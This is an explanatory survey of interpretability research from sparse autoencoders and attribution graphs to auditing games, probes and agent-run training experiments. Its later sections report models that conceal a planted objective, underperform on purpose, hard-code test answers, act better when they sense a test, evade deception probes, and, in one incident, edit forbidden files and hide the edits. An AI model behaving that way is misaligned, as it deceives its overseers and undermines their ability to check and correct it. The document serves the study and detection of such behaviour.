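In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and proposed finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a few active features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of unit values at one point in the model for one token, the encoder calculates how active each feature is:

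f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original values from the features:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The weights W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d are the autoencoder's parameters. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has a length of 1. Training minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

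The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the autoencoder has already found the five directions and receives the values 0.31 and 0.95. A car at strength 1 gives zero reconstruction error, but so do a cat and a tree at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the car and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the car. For rare features this is usually correct, but if a cat and a tree are in fact present, the autoencoder will make the same mistake as the network.

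The penalty also shrinks the features it keeps. For a single feature with a true strength of a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a car feature with a true strength of 1 is recorded as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is set to zero. Later designs reduce this shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of features for each token instead of penalizing their strength. Researchers still have to choose the penalty or the number of features, as well as the size of the dictionary, so the list of features depends partly on these choices.

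In a 2023 study, Anthropic applied the method to a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted 4,096 features. A person rated samples of the neurons and features for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. According to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), the researchers did not know how many features the model had or how they would know when they had found them all. They thought finding them all might take more computing power than training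 the model had.

Features come without names, so practitioners usually label one by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. Another model can then test the label by using it to predict the feature's activity in new text. Different language models can label the same feature differently. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, one language model labelled a feature from the open model Qwen3-32B "the impact, the most, the risks", while another described it as a detector of common function words, such as "the" and "is". The first label might mislead a practitioner looking for signs that a model was thinking about risk.

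A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's internal activity also loses information. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced some of the model's internal activity with the reconstruction, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The missing part has no labels, so nobody can tell whether it matters for a given question. Even in networks with random weights, sparse autoencoders find features that people can label, possibly because the text itself has structure. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature.

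### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

A dictionary shows which features are active but not how they produce an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace the influence of one feature on another for a single prompt. Language models alternate layers of neurons with attention layers, which carry information from one token's position to another. The method works as follows:

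1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron layers from their input by way of sparse features.
2. Run the prompt through the model and record which features are active. Hold the attention pattern fixed, and add a correction for everything the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate each feature's contribution to later features and to the answer by multiplying its activity by the connecting weight. An activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 make a contribution of 2.
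4. Remove the weak connections, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. Suppress or amplify a group in the original model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The dictionaries are large even for small models. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 589,824 features, or 16 per neuron, for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

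One of the clearest graphs shows Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total of about 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for a total ending in 5. Together, the rough total and the last digit are enough to determine the model's answer of 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

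The last-digit features were also active in quite different texts. For instance, they helped the model predict the year of a journal volume, which involves adding the volume number to the year the journal started. This suggests that the model had learned a general component for addition rather than just memorising the sum.

When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure, and the model didn't mention either path. It had probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and to do addition by predicting correct answers, and nothing in its training forced its description to match its method. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied the related subject of verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can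 put into words.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation, and one for a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours to understand. The graphs also take the attention pattern as given, so they can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. In a companion study, the largest set of features for a smaller model, used without corrections, reproduced that model's most likely next token only about half the time. A practitioner can use an attribution graph as a detailed hypothesis about one answer, but can't assume that every answer has a useful graph.

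### Cammarata's return to neurons

Nick Cammarata helped make the case for abandoning neurons but has since rejected much of it. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that researchers misread the original examples from InceptionV1.

If the network had stored cars among the dog neurons, later neurons would have to read the car signal back out. Cammarata now says that none do, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He attributes InceptionV1's messy later layers to its architecture and to weak tools. When the architecture was improved to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that practitioners can make an image model more readable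 without making it smaller.

Cammarata also has a new interpretation of the neuron for cats and cars as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* says that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activity. According to the Hindustan Times, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. These extra pictures make the interpretation more convincing, because a phrase invented to cover cats and cars would rarely cover pool tables as well.

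The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar case from the essay in *I Can See Everything*. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns text into apparently random characters. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". Someone who couldn't read Base64 would have called this neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the beginning and the end would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

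His argument doesn't refute the results from Elhage's toy networks, which store five features in two units. The disagreement is about how often large networks do the same. Evidence from image classifiers can't settle this for language models, which have to represent many more rare concepts.

### Whether 1.7% became 90%

The figures that drew most attention compare Cammarata's recent audits with a project he started at OpenAI. In 2023 that project had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activity word by word. For 1.7% of the neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was above 0.7, which means that the description accounted for about half the variation. The newer figures use a different standard:

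| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share called readable | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Coverage | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 | Preliminary audit |
| Standard | Description predicts activity | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |

With a sample of 500, chance would move the 70% by only about 4 percentage points either way. The change of standard matters much more. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It clearly has one main function, but one could not predict the weak responses from the label "*Titanic*", so the neuron could pass the 2026 standard and fail the one from 2023.

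The figure for Qwen3-32B also differs because Cammarata counts each neuron's two poles, strongly positive and strongly negative, separately. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two successes. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. He says another 7% of poles have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

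Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one thing. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Some of the increase is probably real, since language models now write much better descriptions than GPT-4 did in 2023. To find out how much, someone would have to repeat the 2023 prediction test on GPT-2 XL with new descriptions.

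Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The neuron for "iy" illustrates the problem, because a generous enough reader can link almost any two phrases through a chain of associations. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for describing neurons, instead sorts the texts that activate a neuron into groups and describes each group separately. This method might produce several meanings for a neuron where Cammarata sees one meaning with offshoots.

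### Testing the descriptions

A description that predicts what a neuron does is useful even if people disagree about whether it captures a single meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November 2026 by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported tests of such descriptions on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Automated agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A language model that read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

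Random text is an easy comparison for testing a neuron's description, because few random passages have anything to do with, say, Colorado. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage out of 100, and a judge using the description correctly classifies 95% of both active and inactive passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge will pick 95 of the 100 active ones but also 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only 16% of its picks will be right. Passages about Utah would be a harder test of whether the description is specific enough.

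In another, more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage they considered repairable, so the descriptions captured a good part of what the neurons do in the model. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

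They also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step, except in one set of neurons that is always in use. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that people studying the model can ignore most weak activity, including much of what makes neurons look polysemantic. But a small rise in average loss could hide serious damage to a rare skill, and rare behaviour may be what a practitioner needs to check.

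Both Goodfire papers come from a company with a commercial interest in readable networks, but other researchers have reached partly similar results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they developed a method for tracing circuits through neurons. If this holds widely, practitioners can avoid the errors that come from using a second network, the autoencoder, to interpret the first.

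*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026) proposed looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

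Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This suggests that someone investigating a particular answer will seldom have to separate two meanings of the same neuron. A neuron may still add different concepts in different sentences, so the result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

### From single neurons to whole answers

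Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had a perfect label. He doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could, when active together, be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or more.

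Most combinations presumably do nothing special, and researchers have started to look for those that do. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that support a common computation, without specifying the computation in advance. It found thousands, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 of a layer's 14,336 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour within at least one layer. The method found no such group on the other prompts, and a group within one layer doesn't explain the rest of the model's computation.

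Growth in model size makes complete explanations harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in their loss within 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had reported. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high.

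The published dimensions of these models imply a rise from roughly 14,000 neurons per token to nearly 290,000. At one second per label, a person would need about ten working days to read the labels for a single token, before considering the connections. Automated agents would have to do most of this reading, and the practitioner would depend on their summary.

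## Whether reading the internals helps to find faults, 2025 to 2026

Labels for neurons and features are useful to a practitioner if they help find, explain or repair a fault better than running the model on well-chosen inputs. Since 2025 researchers have tested this more directly, often by planting a fault in a language model and asking people or software to find it, much as Adebayo's team had done with image classifiers.

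### Four teams and a planted objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. Developers often fine-tune an assistant using scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings and makes systematic mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for example giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and trained the assistant on documents that presented them as real. They then trained it to exploit most of these mistakes. It also began to exploit the rest, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Further training made it conceal this objective.

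Four teams who knew nothing about the training then looked for the problem. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and behavioural techniques such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation. The training data included the documents about reward models, so a team with a clue could search the data and find the objective described there.

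The game shows that an audit can succeed, but it provides little evidence of how much the internal methods contributed. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and the lack of either could explain its failure. Even the effect of access as a whole is uncertain, because if access didn't matter and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the one with the least access.

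More games of this kind are hard to arrange. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out that people can't play again once they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that there are few experts to recruit. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model so that others could test their own methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

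In December 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues reported a worse result from a harder game. Auditors examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests, and could not reliably tell these from the honest ones. Conversation alone failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker ones well. Methods that read the models' internals were more promising but raised false alarms.

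### Fifty-six models with secret habits

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to run more audits. They planted 14 habits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Some copies flattered users, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code.

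Half the models learned their habit from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them then had one of two kinds of training in keeping it secret, which made 56 models in total. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. It finished each investigation with ten guesses, and a success meant that at least one was right:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses internal activity | Success |
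|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three tools were no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the auditor didn't use them well. The auditor never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

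The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted time on.

In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped an auditor find a model's bias. The model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the auditor noticed this in only one of 16 ordinary investigations. When the autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, the auditor asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16. But two of the tools that used only text found it in 15 of 16.

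In another case, the auditor missed the meaning of a good clue. The model being audited cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder found a feature in it for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model's solutions were genuine. A person might have done better, though the data scientists in Kaur's study also had trouble diagnosing problems from correct plots.

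A practitioner could not rely on any of these tools alone. Even the best one produced no correct guess in 42% of investigations, and a real auditor would have to check all ten guesses without an answer key. The planted habits may also be easier to find than natural faults, because Sheshadri and colleagues added each one through short, narrow fine-tuning. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The most successful tools don't need access to the model's weights, but they do need control over the exact text that the model continues, which many commercial services don't allow.

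### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's researchers had an easier starting point in 2025, since they already knew the fault. GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and they wanted to know why. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the model's internal activity before and after such training:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer.
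2. Run 44 test questions through the original model and the fine-tuned one, and rank the features by how much their average activity rose.
3. Amplify each of the top 1,000 features in the original model to see whether it starts to misbehave, and suppress the most effective ones in the fine-tuned model to see whether it stops.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

The third step is called steering. If x is the list of unit values and d is the direction of a feature, steering replaces x with

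x′ = x + αd

where a positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In the pentagon example, a cat gives the two units values of 1.00 and 0.00. Adding the car direction once changes them to 1.31 and 0.95, and the reading for a car rises from 0.31 to 1.31. The reading for a cat also rises, from 1 to 1.31, because the two directions overlap. Strong steering can therefore disturb much else in a model, and the researchers limited its strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

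Ten features could make GPT-4o misbehave. The strongest responded to the speech of morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a model to play a villain, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Several others responded to sarcasm. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Such a character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthened the whole character, including its opinions on subjects the examples never mentioned.

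The toxic persona feature became much more active when 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at higher proportions, 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A practitioner monitoring the feature could therefore have checked the data before the model gave misaligned answers.

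The feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, but luck could have contributed to this result. Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose in nine of those misaligned models, and with so many to choose from, some could match well by chance, as happened when Freedman screened random numbers. Steering is better evidence, because it changed what the model did. Later work on other models also supports the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. By steering single features, they made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or brought a misaligned model almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about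 villains and domination.

GPT-4o was easy to repair. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original rates after 180 steps. The repair was ordinary fine-tuning that didn't use the features, so it didn't require looking inside the model.

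Reading text might also have provided the explanation, at least for models that reason in writing. After OpenAI rewarded its o3-mini model for insecure code, the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". In February 2026 Elias Kempf and colleagues found that a language model comparing two models' answers could describe their differences about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. But neither reading the reasoning nor comparing answers would easily explain the result with 5% bad examples, where the answers still looked normal.

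A practitioner who doesn't know what to look for would have to start without the 44 test questions. When the researchers ranked the features by activity on the fine-tuning examples alone, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still in the top 100. Reading 100 labels is feasible, but the researchers did not test whether doing so would identify the cause of an unknown fault. They also warn that the fault they studied was easy to measure and came from brief training, which changes a model less than a full training run does.

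### Simple probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler method. They wanted to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, even when users disguised them. A linear probe is a logistic regression with internal unit values as its inputs:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that a request is harmful, and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. The alternative probes applied the regression to only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected these probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a regression on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on spurious cues.

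The probes were fitted to 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises absent from the training requests. The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training requests well. About 20 features fitted them and did well on similar new requests, but noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

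The autoencoder caused part of the difficulty by discarding useful information. A linear probe's AUC on the unfamiliar requests fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 when the probe used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, reported similar results in 2025 on a wide range of data sets. Autoencoders occasionally outperformed simpler methods, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

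The autoencoder did reveal a fault in DeepMind's own data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because the harmful requests were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this cue and others before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder's findings. However, Kantamneni's team could find such cues without an autoencoder by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

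These results are compatible with OpenAI's. A probe needs labelled examples of the fault, so it suits a practitioner who knows what to detect. OpenAI instead used an autoencoder to suggest possible causes that nobody had labelled. DeepMind's team still gave its autoencoder research a lower priority, reasoning that a major advance should have produced more clear successes by then. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gives a more optimistic view of future autoencoder designs, but recommends that researchers judge them on useful tasks.

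### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks produce similar false findings. Adebayo's team had found saliency maps that hardly changed when they randomised the weights, and later researchers obtained sensible-looking results from random networks with probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing methods. The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

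p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, the p-value is 0.01 if none does as well as the trained network and 0.31 if 30 do. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none does as well, and the copies need no training.

The first test used film reviews and BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer could tell positive reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even in a random network, a review that contains "dreadful" produces different activity from one that contains "superb", and a probe can learn that difference. So the probes' accuracy was not enough to show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, though many researchers would have read it that way.

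Other findings weakened but did not disappear when trained models were compared with random copies. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies, but the margin was much smaller than the margin over guessing. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe on the initial representations of place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the final layer, while the trained layers slightly increased it. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

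An explanation can beat a random network, which is a low standard, and still be one of several that fit equally well. In the paper's example, two internal units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An investigator who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the output, while one who switches off A finds the same of B, so they might publish different single-unit circuits for the same network.

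They could settle the matter by forcing one unit to 1 when the input is 0:

| Explanation | Predicted output with A forced to 1 | Predicted output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 |
| Actual output | 1 | 1 |

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which of the many possible interventions will distinguish between the explanations. A practitioner who switches off a suspected feature and sees no change can't conclude that it was irrelevant, because another part of the network may have taken over its role. Similarly, amplifying any of the ten persona features could make GPT-4o misbehave, so seeing this effect from one feature doesn't prove that fine-tuning worked mainly through it.

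### How much understanding to aim for

In late 2025, in response to results like these, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems that people can test today. Researchers would start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these failed. They could still explore out of curiosity, but they would have a time limit and had to test their findings on a task at the end. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple and boring but effective. He said he wanted a portfolio of methods because no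 single one would give enough confidence.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim in December 2025. He argued that someone who understands a mechanism can find the real cause of a fault, while trying fixes until the symptom disappears may leave the cause in place. He also thought the field could measure its progress well by checking whether its circuits were getting smaller while still accounting for the model's behaviour. Other defenders add that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises keeping interpretability's tools but judging them by whether a chosen score improves.

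For a practitioner responsible for a model this year, the pragmatic approach is clearly the better guide. The linear probe took less work than the autoencoder and performed better. Gao's argument matters more for faults that nobody has thought to label, because a proxy task requires defining success in advance. The auditing games were meant to avoid this by hiding the answer from the investigator, but someone still had to choose the fault.

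### Language models with few connections

Gao's own evidence came from networks that he and his colleagues had designed to be readable. In November 2025 they described small language models trained so that nearly all their weights were exactly zero. Each neuron connected to only a few others, so the researchers had far fewer connections to follow than in an ordinary network.

One model had learned to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Its circuit worked in three stages:

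1. Two neurons in an early layer detect that a quotation mark has appeared and whether it is single or double.
2. An attention layer finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the current position.
3. The model predicts a closing mark of that type.

The researchers confirmed the circuit by showing that the model could still do the task when they removed the rest of the network, but not when they removed only the circuit. Across their test tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

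This is close to what Rudin asked for, a network with readability built in instead of an explanation added later. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, which rules out the method for large commercial models for now. A sparse model that could answer questions on almost any subject would also still need an enormous number of small circuits.

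### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers of large models publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and Anthropic has begun to include evidence from the model's internals in its own. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave the investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, as a good example of useful work. During safety tests, the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested. The tests themselves might therefore have caused its good behaviour, and more tests of the same kind could not settle whether they had.

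Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activity associated with recognising a test, and used steering to suppress them. The model misbehaved more often when some of these directions were suppressed, so its ordinary test results had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. Nanda noted that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. Steering can have side effects because unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars, can overlap in the model's activity, so the results are only a rough estimate of how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

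The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, used internal evidence to interpret incidents that Anthropic had already noticed. In one, which behavioural monitoring had found, an early version of the model gained permission to edit files it was not supposed to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had represented its actions as deceptive, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

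Readers of a system card can rarely check such claims, because they have no access to the weights or the feature dictionaries and usually can't tell how many features the researchers looked at before choosing which to report. For the dead-salmon test, a developer would also have to report how often features with similarly alarming labels are active during innocent work.

### Training on internal measurements

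Goodfire wants to use measurements of a model's internals during training. In February 2026 it described a method for reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Probes checked the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B for signs that a claim was false, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for withdrawing or correcting such claims. Goodfire reported that the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate and did as well as before on standard tests.

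The main objection is that a measure can stop being informative once training optimises it, a problem that economists know as Goodhart's law. Suppose that a model's tendency to invent facts shows up equally in two units, and that a probe reads only the first. With invented numbers, training that penalises the probe's reading could have either of two results:

| | First unit, read by the probe | Second unit | Invented facts |
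|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40% |
| The model becomes more accurate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| The model only evades the probe | 0.1 | 0.8 | 40% |

The probe reads 0.1 in both cases, so the practitioner can no longer use it to tell success from failure. Written reasoning became similarly unreliable when OpenAI penalised a model for revealing that it intended to cheat.

Internal activity can be manipulated in this way too. In December 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues optimised inputs to evade probes for harmful requests. Their attacks could often cut the share of these requests that a probe caught from 100% to zero, while the model still complied 90% of the time. Goodfire made evasion harder by running its probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could not evade them by moving the information to another unit, because the probes read only the copy's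 units. It could still learn to phrase false claims in ways that the probes on the copy would miss.

In February 2026 Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming tasks where the models tended to cheat, penalizing them when a probe detected deception. Some models became honest, while others learned to write justifications that caused the probe to classify their cheating as honest. A large penalty and a strict limit on how far the model could move from its starting point together tended to produce honest models. Training on internal measurements can therefore work, but this depends on settings that a practitioner can't verify from the probe alone.

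Steering is another way to use internal directions in training without rewarding the model for a low reading. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that encouraged an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. They added the direction for that trait to the model's activations during training and stopped adding it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, fine-tuning changed the weights less to produce it.

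Whichever method they use, practitioners need evidence that did not influence training. For hallucinations, they can have people check a sample of the model's claims against reliable sources. Deception is harder to check this way, because the practitioner may not know which answers are deceptive. A second probe, kept out of training like a test set, offers some protection, but both probes may fail together if they rely on the same units.

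## AI agents that build the models, 2025 to 2026

The researchers who trained models on internal measurements still decided which experiments to run. Since 2025 they have begun to hand over this step too. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. Developers now use agents to write training code, run experiments and review other agents' work, so a practitioner may receive a finished change to a model along with an AI-written explanation of why the change works.

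### Propose, run, keep or drop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent improve the code that trains a language model. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change to the training code, such as different starting weights.
2. Edit the code and train the model.
3. Read the model's score on validation data.
4. Keep the change if the score is the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

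The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. In one published session it fell from 0.998 to 0.970. Fortune (2026) describes a longer run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

A loop like this also keeps some changes by luck. Suppose all 700 changes were useless and the score varied only by chance. The first change would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 is about 6, so the agent would keep about six useless changes. It kept 20, which is well above that, and the gain on the larger model is better evidence because the agent had not used that model to select the changes.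 To find out which of the 20 matter, someone would have to remove them one at a time and retrain.

AutoML also tries many options and keeps the best, but somebody first has to list what it may vary. Auto-sklearn's list had 110 hyperparameters, so anyone could see what the search had left out. An agent has no such list, because it can replace the optimiser, restructure the network or write a method nobody had thought of. The usual calculation for random search doesn't apply either, because that calculation needs a defined range of settings.

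The agent leaves the practitioner better informed in one respect. Unlike Freedman's regression program, it keeps a log with a row for every experiment, including the failures, and a person can read 700 rows in an afternoon. Each row gives the score and a short description.

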